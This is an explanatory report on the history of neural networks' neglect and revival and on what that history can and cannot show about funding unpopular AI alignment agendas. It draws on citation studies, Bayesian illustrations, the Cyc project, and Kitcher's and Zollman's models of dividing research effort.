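# Alignment agendas defended by analogy to the neglect of neural networks

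## How neural networks were set aside and came back

Neural networks, the models behind today's leading AI systems, were out of favour for long periods before they came to dominate the field. Some supporters of unpopular research on AI safety point to that history, or to others like it, as a reason to keep funding their own work. Many others cite different precedents or none.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. It is divided into agendas, each with its own assumptions, methods and open problems, and this report concerns three of the less popular ones. Agent foundations uses mathematical and conceptual methods to study what goals, agency and optimisation are, independent of any one kind of AI. Brain-like AGI safety studies how to control a hypothetical future AI, different from language models, that would have abilities as general as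 a person's and use learning principles similar to those of the human brain. Proof-based safety, also called formal approaches, seeks mathematical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour.

Mainstream alignment work, meaning research on the safety of large language models and the systems that developers build from them, has far more people and money than these three combined, in good part because the companies that sell the models pay for it. The exact shares depend on what one counts as part of each field. Proof-based safety overlaps with formal verification, an older field in which engineers prove that software and chips meet a specification, and a mathematician who studies idealised agents may not consider herself an alignment researcher. How neglected neural networks were also depends a good deal on what one counts.

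A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, from data. Connectionism is the view that such networks can explain and produce intelligence. Symbolic AI, its main rival for decades, builds intelligence from explicit rules and logical representations. Neglect here means having few researchers and little money compared with rival directions at the same time. Vindication means that a neglected direction later became generally accepted as right because of results others could check.

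Much of the popular history comes from researchers on the winning side. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than forty works on the history of machine learning and warned that practitioners' accounts focus on events close to their authors and can spread false claims. The fullest outside account of the early decades is *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis by a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants in 1989. Olazaran defends the theory that scientific disputes end when one side has gathered more allies and resources, and that its "technical superiority" is a result of the dispute ending and never the cause. His interviews are more useful because they do not always fit this theory.

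### The perceptron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed a version that could learn, called the perceptron. He announced it to the press in 1958, with US Navy backing, and then built it as a machine called the Mark I. Fixed connections ran from its 400 light sensors to 512 association units, and connections with adjustable weights ran from those to eight output units. When the machine misclassified a pattern, it shifted the adjustable weights toward the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights performs a given classification, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became his chief opponent,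 later admitted that he had not believed this at first.

Rosenblatt promised much more. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) reprints a 1957 passage that raises the prospect of "concept formation, language translation, collation of military intelligence". In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the finished machine was about a year away and would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training. One scientist called Rosenblatt a press agent's dream, which was a fair complaint about the publicity.

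Rosenblatt's technical writing was more sober. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, and Olazaran shows that these included most of the limitations his critics later raised. The simple perceptron judged similarity by how much two figures overlapped on the retina, so a machine trained to recognise a square on the left would not recognise the same square on the right. It also could not reliably separate a figure from its background. The fourth problem on the list was the lack of an efficient way to train the connections below the last layer, which shaped the field for the next twenty years.

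### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and people in computing remembered their quarrels at conferences around 1960 as very entertaining to watch. In 1963 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons cannot do. Their book, *Perceptrons*, came out in 1969.

The best-known example is exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ ≥ 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. Adding one unit between input and output solves the problem. The added unit fires only when both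 inputs are on, and it then inhibits the output unit enough to stop it from firing. This was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used the same example in a 1961 review, where he added that networks of several layers can compute any logical function and that nobody had a general way of training the intermediate layers.

Minsky and Papert went further in their own theorems. They assumed that each association unit receives input from only a small part of the retina, since the appeal of the perceptron lay in combining many pieces of local evidence at once. They called the largest number of inputs to any association unit the *order* of the perceptron, and asked how the order must grow with the size of the picture. For parity (whether the number of lit points is odd or even), at least one unit must receive input from every point in the retina. For connectedness (whether the lit points form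 one object), the order must grow without limit as the retina grows.

One version of the connectedness argument applies to perceptrons whose units each see only a small circular patch. It uses a long figure whose left and right ends can each take two forms. The figure starts in two pieces. Altering either end alone connects it, but altering both leaves it in two pieces. No unit sees both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add. Altering either end alone must raise the sum from below the threshold to above it, so altering both raises it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the broken figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends as inputs. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary serial computer can determine connectedness with very little memory.

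Minsky and Papert had proved that a perceptron with one trainable layer and local units cannot make certain global judgements at any reasonable size. They had proved nothing about training networks with several adjustable layers. Their view that the extension would be "sterile" was an opinion, and Olazaran rightly classes it as intuitive judgement. Retellings tend not to separate the theorem from the opinion. Even *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a careful quantitative history, states that the two men demonstrated that neural networks could not compute exclusive-or "and therefore had no future", though it notes that the target was a simplified single-layer machine.

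Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people cannot see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can look at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it has an odd number of dots. This is a good point about modelling human perception but a weak defence of perceptrons as practical machines. Olazaran observes that neural network researchers tended to appeal to the brain when their machines had problems and to forget it when they worked.

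Minsky and Papert have both been frank about their motives. Papert wrote in 1988 that there was "some hostility" in the energy behind the research, and that they had wanted to stop money and effort from going to misleading applications. Minsky told Olazaran that the perceptron groups had been seeking funds for bigger machines while getting nowhere. These motives are relevant to how hard the two pressed their case, but they don't affect the validity of the theorems.

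### Why the laboratories left

Most of the decline in neural network research came before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. Two of the three main American groups had given up on neural networks by about 1966.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had a reliable rule for training one layer of weights and spent years looking for one that would train several. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that he could not imagine how to do it. His single-layer rule was working very well in adaptive antennas, so he turned to that work. At the Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group had built a network machine called Minos and could not train several layers either. "That was most critical. Everybody was aware of that problem," Rosen recalled. As the project's money ran out, the group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach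 them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI, and moved on to a mobile robot named Shakey. Only Rosenblatt's group kept going, increasingly isolated, until he died in a boating accident in 1971. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) dates the start of the first decline to about 1965 on the same evidence.

Minsky's part was larger than the publication date suggests. He had been making his arguments in public since the late 1950s and had consulted for Rosen's institute a couple of times, and Rosen remembered him as having "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Funding also mattered. According to Cardon and colleagues, citing the sociologist James Fleck, a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research funding from the Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, between 1964 and 1974. Rosen needed up to two years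 to sell the robot to ARPA, because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew his background. Still, Widrow and Rosen describe a technical obstacle first and politics second, and they had no reason to flatter Minsky. Their accounts in Olazaran's interviews fit poorly with his theory that technical merit is only decided afterwards.

The critics of the 1960s were right that single-layer perceptrons were severely limited, that performance dropped as tasks got harder, that nobody could train deeper networks, and that Rosenblatt's publicity had exaggerated his results. But they wrongly concluded that because no one had found a training rule for deeper networks, none was worth looking for. Many of them also overestimated the alternative, symbolic AI, which lost funding during some of the same years as connectionism. The US National Research Council cut off machine translation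 in 1966, the Shakey robot lost its military funding in the 1970s, and James Lighthill's 1973 report helped end public support in Britain.

Later accounts simplified this history. In a 1996 article, Olazaran describes an "official history" in which Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible. He attributes this version to symbolic AI's need for a founding justification once it had become an established discipline. Researchers rewrote it after neural networks revived. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that the standard version gave him a part in "a romantic story" that resembled a fairytale. Anyone who cites this history as a precedent should know which version they are using.

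### Backpropagation

In June 1979 Geoffrey Hinton, who had trained in psychology and AI, and James Anderson organised a meeting in La Jolla, California. An interdisciplinary group grew out of it, working on what it called parallel distributed processing. It chose this name because "connectionism" had a bad reputation. The group published two volumes in 1986. That year, a *Nature* paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams described the training method that Widrow and Rosen had lacked.

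Backpropagation depends on replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve f, so that a small change in any weight causes a small, calculable change in the output error E. Unit j receives the weighted sum zⱼ of the signals aᵢ from the units below it and sends on f(zⱼ). Write δⱼ for the rate at which the error changes as zⱼ changes. For output units δⱼ follows directly from the difference between the actual and the desired answer. For a hidden unit it follows from the units k that it feeds:

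δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

The procedure starts at the output and works down, with each layer reusing the values just computed for the layer above. It then changes every weight wᵢⱼ by a small step proportional to −aᵢδⱼ, which reduces the error. The procedure thus works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, which researchers in the 1960s had been unable to do.

Cardon and colleagues note that Linnainmaa in 1970, Werbos in 1974 and LeCun in 1985 had formulated backpropagation before Rumelhart and his co-authors. The mathematics was therefore in print within about a year of *Perceptrons*, but it took sixteen more years to change the field. One plausible reason is that few people were still working on the problem it solved. If so, neglect delayed progress more than the technical difficulty alone would have, and this part of the history most helps people who argue for continuing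 unfashionable work.

Neural networks came back quickly. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky wrote in 1988, in a passage Chauvet quotes, that connectionism had grown in half a decade from "an obscure cult claiming a few true believers" into a vigorous movement. A conference on Neural Information Processing Systems began in 1987. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) repeats the historian Jon Guice's estimate that publications on neural networks grew tenfold between 1980 and 1990, though from a low base. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that all discussion of neural networks had vanished from the AI textbooks of the 1980s, while Russell and Norvig's standard text of 1995 gave them one chapter out of twenty-seven. By the mid-1990s, he writes, computer scientists thought of networks as new, though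 in the late 1970s the field had considered them old and discredited.

### The second decline and ImageNet

The enthusiasm lasted less than ten years. Cardon and colleagues report that from about 1995 to 2007, institutional support for the core group of neural network researchers became very rare and conferences rejected their papers. This time the competition came from within machine learning, from the support-vector machine, which appeared in 1992. It finds the boundary that best separates two classes of examples, and it did very well on the small datasets of the period.

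The support-vector machine also had a theoretical advantage. Training either kind of model means searching for the parameter values that give the least error. A support-vector machine's error surface is convex, shaped like a single bowl, so a search that runs downhill ends at the best solution. A neural network's surface has many low points, and the search may settle in a poor one. One French pioneer of deep learning remembered reviewers objecting for years that neural networks were "not convex".

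Some of the case against networks was sound. They came with no guarantees, and few people could get them to work. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that perhaps five laboratories in the world knew how. The same researcher remembered Yann LeCun, who had built networks that read handwritten digits, presenting a ten-layer network that did no better than existing methods and blaming the shortage of data. The handwriting systems also looked suspicious. Peter Norvig, in an interview that Liu excerpts, recalled researchers discussing what to change to handle a single awkward example, which is a common way to overestimate how well a method generalises. For these reasons, a sensible young researcher in 2003 could have chosen to work on something else.

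The mistake was to treat the missing guarantee as evidence of bad results. LeCun criticized this reasoning in a 2007 talk titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", given at an unofficial meeting that the connectionists held in a Vancouver hotel after the Neural Information Processing Systems conference rejected their papers. He showed networks outperforming support-vector machines and argued that when a method keeps working without a guarantee, the theory needs fixing. Later experience supported him. With large amounts of training data, networks have many adequate solutions and enough redundancy to find one. Liu remarks that this second decline was less dramatic than the fight over the perceptron. Nobody wrote a book against networks, and people just lost interest in them.

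The result that changed minds came in October 2012, at a European computer vision conference. ImageNet was a contest in classifying photographs, with 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had entered a deep network that ran on graphics processors. One researcher who described the session to Cardon and colleagues remembered error rates of about 27 per cent for the best rival systems and 17 per cent for Hinton's. He was recalling these figures six years later, but the size of the gap explains the reaction. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of the dataset, asked LeCun whether these models really differed from those of the 1980s, and he is said to have answered that they were exactly the same. His answer left out the enormous growth in computing power and data. The result was still a vindication, because Hinton's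 team had won on a public benchmark they had not designed, in front of the people who had doubted them.

### How deep the neglect went

Citation counts give a less bleak picture than the memoirs. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science database for publications using each school's vocabulary, and found 65,522 on the symbolic side and 106,278 on the connectionist side. They then compared how often each group's work was cited in each period up to 2005. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s. Connectionist work was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, at the start of the period their interviewees describe as "a colossal winter".

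The chart and the recollections of neglect can both be accurate. The connectionist search terms include "artificial neural network", a phrase that engineers in any industry might use for a modest forecasting tool, so the count includes many people who had never heard of the disputes at the machine learning conferences. The symbolic side was also shrinking. Communications of the ACM reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, which would raise the connectionists' relative standing even if their own work had not grown. And neither set of search terms includes the support-vector machine, which was beating neural networks at the time. The chart is good evidence about the first decline, but for the second it shows only that neural networks were in wide use. The neglect that LeCun and Hinton remember was among the leading researchers in machine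 learning and computer vision, who decided which papers were accepted.

The first decline was deeper, but it was also limited. Minsky and Papert estimated that perhaps a hundred groups had once experimented with perceptrons, so the drop was large, and military funding was concentrated on a few favoured groups, which left little for anyone else. But the ideas stayed in use elsewhere. Widrow's training rule was used in echo cancellers and modems, and he liked to say that even the cheapest modem contained a neural net with one neuron. Haigh, drawing on the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, points to a separate pattern recognition community, much of it in engineering schools, that had never taken its direction from the AI laboratories.

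During the second decline, funding came from a few places. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had backed LeCun's work on digit recognition since the 1980s, with training data from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Universities paid researchers' salaries. Hinton was at Toronto, having left Carnegie Mellon partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. LeCun later worked at New York University, Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal, and Jürgen Schmidhuber led a group in Lugano.

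The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported the circle around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio through the 2000s. Cardon and colleagues call this their exclusive support, which is better read as meaning that CIFAR was the only funder willing to pay for neural networks as such when conferences were refusing the papers. It can hardly be literally true, since all three men had university posts, and it leaves out Schmidhuber. By 2009 Microsoft had brought Hinton in for a summer project on speech recognition, and within months he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had spent more than a decade building.

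## What one vindicated idea can prove about other neglected ideas

A person who cites neural networks in defence of an unpopular research direction may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that neglect does not show a direction to be wrong. A stronger claim is that a field should keep some of its money on unpopular directions. The strongest is that the particular direction being defended is probably right. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, but it is easy to move from one to the next because the same story seems to illustrate all of them.

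One vindicated idea is enough to show that experts' neglect of a research direction does not prove it wrong. Neural networks are one example, and continental drift is another. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher recalls that in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Only a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had moved.

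Neglect is still evidence against an idea, though. Researchers often have good reasons for leaving a direction, as Widrow and Rosen did, so someone who knows only that most experts have left it should think it less likely to be right than the one they moved to. But this evidence doesn't grow much with time. Once nobody works on an idea, few new results about it appear, and later researchers may adopt the opinion of the people who left, so twenty years of neglect can reflect only that first judgement.

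### The odds for a particular direction

How much should one famous success raise the odds that another neglected direction is right? The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that, before looking at any cases, someone thinks about one neglected direction in twenty is right. A Beta distribution can express a belief about an unknown rate. Its two parameters work like running counts of successes and failures, and its average is successes divided by the total. Beta(1, 19) therefore represents a 1/20, or 5 per cent, chance that a neglected direction is right, held about as firmly as if the person had seen twenty cases. Each new case adds one to the appropriate count.

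Now this person hears about neural networks and counts them as one success. The distribution becomes Beta(2, 19), and the estimate nearly doubles to 2/21, about 9.5 per cent. Suppose the person had instead drawn a fair sample of twenty neglected directions and found that only neural networks turned out right. The other nineteen count as failures, so the distribution becomes Beta(2, 38) and the estimate is 2/40, which is 5 per cent again. The first calculation suffers from survivorship bias because it leaves out the failures that people have forgotten.

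Even 9.5 per cent is too high. It treats neural networks as a case drawn at random, but people cite them because they succeeded. The listener learns only that at least one success was available to cite. If a fraction θ of neglected directions are right, and the speaker could have picked from N of them, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ. With a large N this is close to 1 whether θ is 5 per cent or 15 per cent, so hearing of a success barely helps to tell those rates apart. Starting from the same Beta(1, 19), learning that at least one of twenty neglected directions was right raises the estimate to about 7.4 per cent. With a pool of a hundred, it rises to only 5.8 per cent. Someone who already had neural networks in mind when settling on 5 per cent should not change the estimate at all.

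Evidence about the research direction itself can raise its probability of being right much more. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If the direction has a feature ten times as common among neglected ideas that were right as among those that were wrong, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. A likeness to neural networks might be such a feature, but the only way to find out is to check how many of the failures had it too. Stubborn pioneers, small budgets and scornful reviewers are probably common among failed ideas as well, so sharing them with neural networks is very weak evidence. A working method that the mainstream overlooked would be stronger evidence.

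### What citation records measure

A fair sample of neglected research programmes is hard to assemble because it would have to include the ones nobody remembers. The closest thing anyone has measured is delayed recognition of individual papers. Citation researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts many citations.

In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) scored 22.4 million papers on how long and how deeply they were neglected before their citations surged. They graphed each paper's yearly citations and drew a straight line from its first year to its peak year. For every year up to the peak, they divided the gap between the line and the actual count by the actual count (or by 1 if the count was zero), then added up the results. A paper whose citations climb steadily scores zero, while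 one that is ignored for decades and then takes off can score in the thousands. The highest score, 11,600, went to Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, whose citations took off in 2002. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical tool, also took off that year.

Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition is "not exceptional", meaning that the scores form a continuous range with no line separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Chance does not explain the pattern. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722. But high scores are uncommon, and about 99 per cent of the papers scored below 33. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), a later attempt to extend the same measure, describes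 delayed recognition as "a more or less rare phenomenon". The two descriptions are compatible, since a continuous range can have very few cases at its far end.

Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports from his earlier work that a deeply neglected paper's chance of becoming widely cited falls steeply the longer the neglect lasts. The length of the neglect mattered less for papers that were cited a little during that time. If research programmes behave similarly, a long wait is mildly bad news for an idea that almost nobody uses, and less so for one with a steady minority of users, as neural networks had.

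Forgotten papers are a poor stand-in for neglected research programmes. A paper can sit unread in a library, but a programme needs salaries every year and trained people to carry it on. Citations also measure use rather than correctness. Ke and colleagues mention Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper on conflict in a small group, which went essentially unnoticed for about thirty years. It became famous because two network scientists used its data to test their own method, not because anyone had vindicated its theory. For about 80 per cent of the thousand papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so many of these papers may have been respectable in their own fields and merely unknown elsewhere.

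A paper's measured recognition depends on who is citing it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scores about 853,000 papers twice, once using citations from other papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation between the two scores was 0.09, close to zero. The data also have a survivorship problem. Ke and colleagues started from 35.2 million papers and kept only those with at least one citation, which excluded nearly 13 million papers that may be recognised later or never.

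### Cyc

The history of AI also includes a long, unfashionable effort that did not pay off. In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a prominent researcher in symbolic AI, began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in formal logic so that a computer could reason with it. Lenat thought that people know a huge number of things too obvious for anyone to put in a book, and that machines would stay stupid until somebody typed them in. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once the system had enough of this knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and by running scientific experiments by itself.

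Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after a person-century of work his team had entered about a million common-sense axioms covering roughly 100,000 general concepts. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that a new company, Lucid, was selling the technology and working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. The system was supposed to give its reasons for each choice. By Liu's count, Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and had cost $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat, who died in August 2023, kept predicting a breakthrough, but Liu concludes that "it never came".

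Lenat's admirers do not think his work on Cyc was wasted. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a Google Fellow, told Stanford Magazine in *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in it, including ways to represent context and to reason at scale, have affected most people's lives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he adds that he never managed to use it. Cyc's contributions are real, but they fall short of vindication because the field never came to accept Lenat's approach.

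Cyc was not neglected in the way that neural networks were. Symbolic AI was the leading school when Lenat started, and 2,000 person-years over four decades averages about fifty people at a time. It became unfashionable while he was working on it. Cyc's failure is also not quite settled. Near the end of his life Lenat argued for combining a system like Cyc with large language models, and in 2005 an observer could have declared neural networks a failure just as convincingly. Still, Cyc shares with neural networks the features that make their history inspiring, such as a determined leader, decades of unfashionable work and confidence that critics had misunderstood the problem. If those features appear in the failure as well as in the success, they are weak evidence about any third case.

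Cyc's failure is also only weak evidence. Adding it to Beta(1, 19) lowers the estimate from 5 per cent to 1/21, about 4.8 per cent. Lenat also had a defence that did not depend on being right. *Douglas B. Lenat* (Erdem, 2023), a notice of his death, quotes him asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". He advised people to take such a chance when it comes, which may be good advice even though those who follow it will usually fail.

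### Paying for a small chance

Lenat's reasoning is based on expected value. A project with chance p of producing something worth V has an expected value of pV, which exceeds its cost C when V/C is greater than 1/p. A direction that is 98 per cent likely to fail is therefore worth funding if success would be worth more than 50 times the cost. For example, a $1 million programme with a 2 per cent chance of producing something worth $60 million has an expected value of $1.2 million.

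This calculation makes the best general case for spending on unpopular directions, and it doesn't depend on any precedent. The history of neural networks helps with one part of it, the value of V, by showing that a direction kept going by university salaries and a few patient funders can turn out to be worth vastly more than it cost. One case can't establish how often this happens, but the calculation can justify the spending even if the chance is small.

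A grant with a 2 per cent chance of success breaks even if success is worth fifty times the cost, but the 2 per cent must be the chance that the money brings about success. This can be far lower than the chance that the idea is correct, because a correct idea may need a hundred times the budget, succeed without the grant, or arrive after the systems it was meant to make safe. If the grant raises the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, success has to be worth five hundred times the cost. The fifty-fold threshold also assumes that the funder would otherwise leave the money in the bank. If the funder could earn back three times its money on a mainstream project, the threshold rises to 150 times the cost.

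AE Studio, a technology consultancy founded in 2016 that has about 120 staff, has turned this argument into a research programme. Alongside its commercial work, it runs a group that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, then prototypes and tests them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment work, estimates that the group has about fifteen full-time staff. One of the group's papers is about making AI agents more honest through what the researchers call neural self-other overlap.

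AE Studio argues that nobody yet knows which ideas will solve alignment, that the range of plausible ones is vast, and that talent and money are concentrated on "a handful of consensus agendas". It therefore proposes taking "many shots on goal". Each neglected approach may have only a small chance of mattering, but pursuing enough of them makes it far more likely that one will work. The company makes this case on its website without appealing to neural networks. It defends pursuing the whole collection and doesn't claim that any one idea in it is probably right.

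The arithmetic behind "many shots on goal" is sound if the shots are independent. Twenty directions with a 2 per cent chance each have a 33 per cent chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 0.33. But neglected directions may fail together. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that none of the twenty applies to the kind of AI that companies end up building, and that otherwise each has a 10 per cent chance. Each direction still has a 2 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 18 per cent. For the same individual odds, a set of directions is more likely to produce a success if they rest on different assumptions, and being unpopular does not make their assumptions different.

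AE Studio also chooses projects by criteria that some neglected agendas would fail. It provides researchers with engineers and computing power "to find out quickly which ones are real", and it prefers methods that make a model more capable as well as safer, because it expects developers to keep them. This is a sensible way to avoid a forty-year project like Cyc, but it favours ideas that can be tested on present-day models. Widrow's search for a way to train several layers would probably have failed such a test.

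### How many researchers to spare

Kitcher's essay is about how much of a field should work on a direction that most of its members think inferior. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any individual the better chance, so the chemists, who are all rational, all choose it. In his story only model-building could have found the structure, and Kitcher writes that the chemists "are still working on the problem."

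Kitcher's solution is to separate the question of which theory to believe from the question of which to work on, which people often confuse. It can be reasonable for everyone to believe that one approach is better and for the community to want a few people working on the other. Following the historian Thomas Kuhn, Kitcher says that Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend the phlogiston theory of burning for as long as he did, but that his persistence did chemistry no harm. A researcher can therefore justify working on an unpopular agenda, and a funder can justify paying for it, even if both think it is probably wrong.

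He also gives the division a mathematical form. Suppose that a method with n workers has a chance p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) of solving the problem, where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. For N workers in all, a better method with p₁ and a worse one with p₂, and on the simplifying assumption that the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the better method is

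n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

and the community should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Some illustrative numbers show what this implies. Let there be 100 workers, let k be 0.05, and let the favourite have a 50 per cent chance and the outsider 2 per cent. The formula puts 82 workers on the favourite and 18 on the outsider. With fewer than about 65 workers, it puts everyone on the favourite.

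So a 2 per cent direction can deserve nearly a fifth of a field, but only because the favourite is already so crowded that its last eighteen workers add almost nothing. Even then, the chance of solving the problem rises only from 49.7 to 50.4 per cent. Applying this to alignment requires an estimate of how quickly returns fall off in mainstream work, and people disagree about that. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. A token share for an outsider of this kind may be wasted, and if the field is too small to staff even one method fully, everyone should work on the better one.

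His version for rival theories gives less support to pursuing unlikely ones. There he assumes that the two theories are almost equally probable, and that a whole community working on a false theory loses as much as it would gain by working on a true one. If one theory instead has a 95 per cent chance of being true and its rival 5 per cent, with losses and gains still equal, dividing the community between them is almost never worthwhile. But if unanimous error is twenty times as bad as unanimous success is good, division is worthwhile even at 5 per cent. Much of the argument for funding unlikely alignment agendas depends on this asymmetry, since people who make that argument tend to think a field-wide mistake could be catastrophic.

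Kitcher shows that ambition can lead some researchers to spread out across methods without any help. A scientist who wants a prize may prefer a less crowded method, where fewer colleagues would share the credit. But he concedes that this fails when the less crowded method is too weak or the field too large. In the example above, each of the hundred workers on the favourite has about a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to switch would have about 0.1 per cent, so nobody switches and a funder has to pay for the eighteen.

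Something like this may be happening in AI as a whole. OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* describes a study by Klinger and colleagues of the topics in about 100,000 AI papers. Topic diversity had grown since the late 2000s but stalled and began to decline from the mid-2010s, as research concentrated on deep learning. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities. The OECD essay argues for protecting the alternatives, partly because a field with only one method is vulnerable if that method has a serious flaw. It also acknowledges that concentration might be efficient, because it keeps people out of dead ends. The study measured only how narrow the research had become, so its results can't show whether anything valuable was lost.

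The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a community can lose a good idea by accident. In his model, each researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods with different, unknown success rates. Everyone uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and their neighbours'. After a run of bad luck, the whole group can abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups that share less information sometimes do better, because they take longer to agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor argue in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that this benefit is confined to problems where the two methods are hard to tell apart.

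Zollman's real-life example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, because he had used the wrong stain. In the standard account, his paper led researchers to abandon the theory that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reviews the English-language literature from the ten years before Palmer's paper and finds that hardly anyone was pursuing the bacterial theory even then. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, others could not replicate their results, and treatments aimed at stomach acid seemed to work. The history of *Perceptrons* is very similar, since the book is blamed for a decline in neural network research that mostly came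 before it.

Radomski and colleagues add that correct ideas which a field abandons too early are "already quite rare". They name Mendelian genetics, continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers as the most prominent cases. They argue that more often a field stays divided and a controversy follows. Their short list can't show how rare such cases are, since it would omit any correct idea that nobody revived. It does suggest that most good ideas keep some defenders without special protection, which weakens the case for funding every abandoned idea.

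Zollman's model also shows that a field can keep its disagreements for too long. When researchers are both very stubborn and poorly informed about one another's results, they may never settle on the better method. He concluded that diversity is useful only for long enough to test each option properly. On this view, a funder who backs a 2 per cent chance should re-estimate it at every renewal, using what the project has produced since the last one. Lenat gave his sponsors a clear test of this kind when he predicted that Cyc would start learning from ordinary text.

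## Brain-like AGI safety and the argument from the human brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his research on a forecast that most of his colleagues reject. He expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI as broadly capable as a person, to be brain-like and not a language model. He thinks the same kind of system will soon afterwards become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. He wants to work out, before anyone can build such a system, how to make it care about human welfare.

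Byrnes wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that he seemed to be the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who held his view of the most likely path. In 2025 he guessed, from impression rather than a survey, that more than 95 per cent of people in alignment, safety and governance see language models as a continuous path to superintelligence. He also opened the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and had to scroll through twenty posts before he found one that neither assumed that path nor concerned today's language models.

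### The cortex as an existence proof

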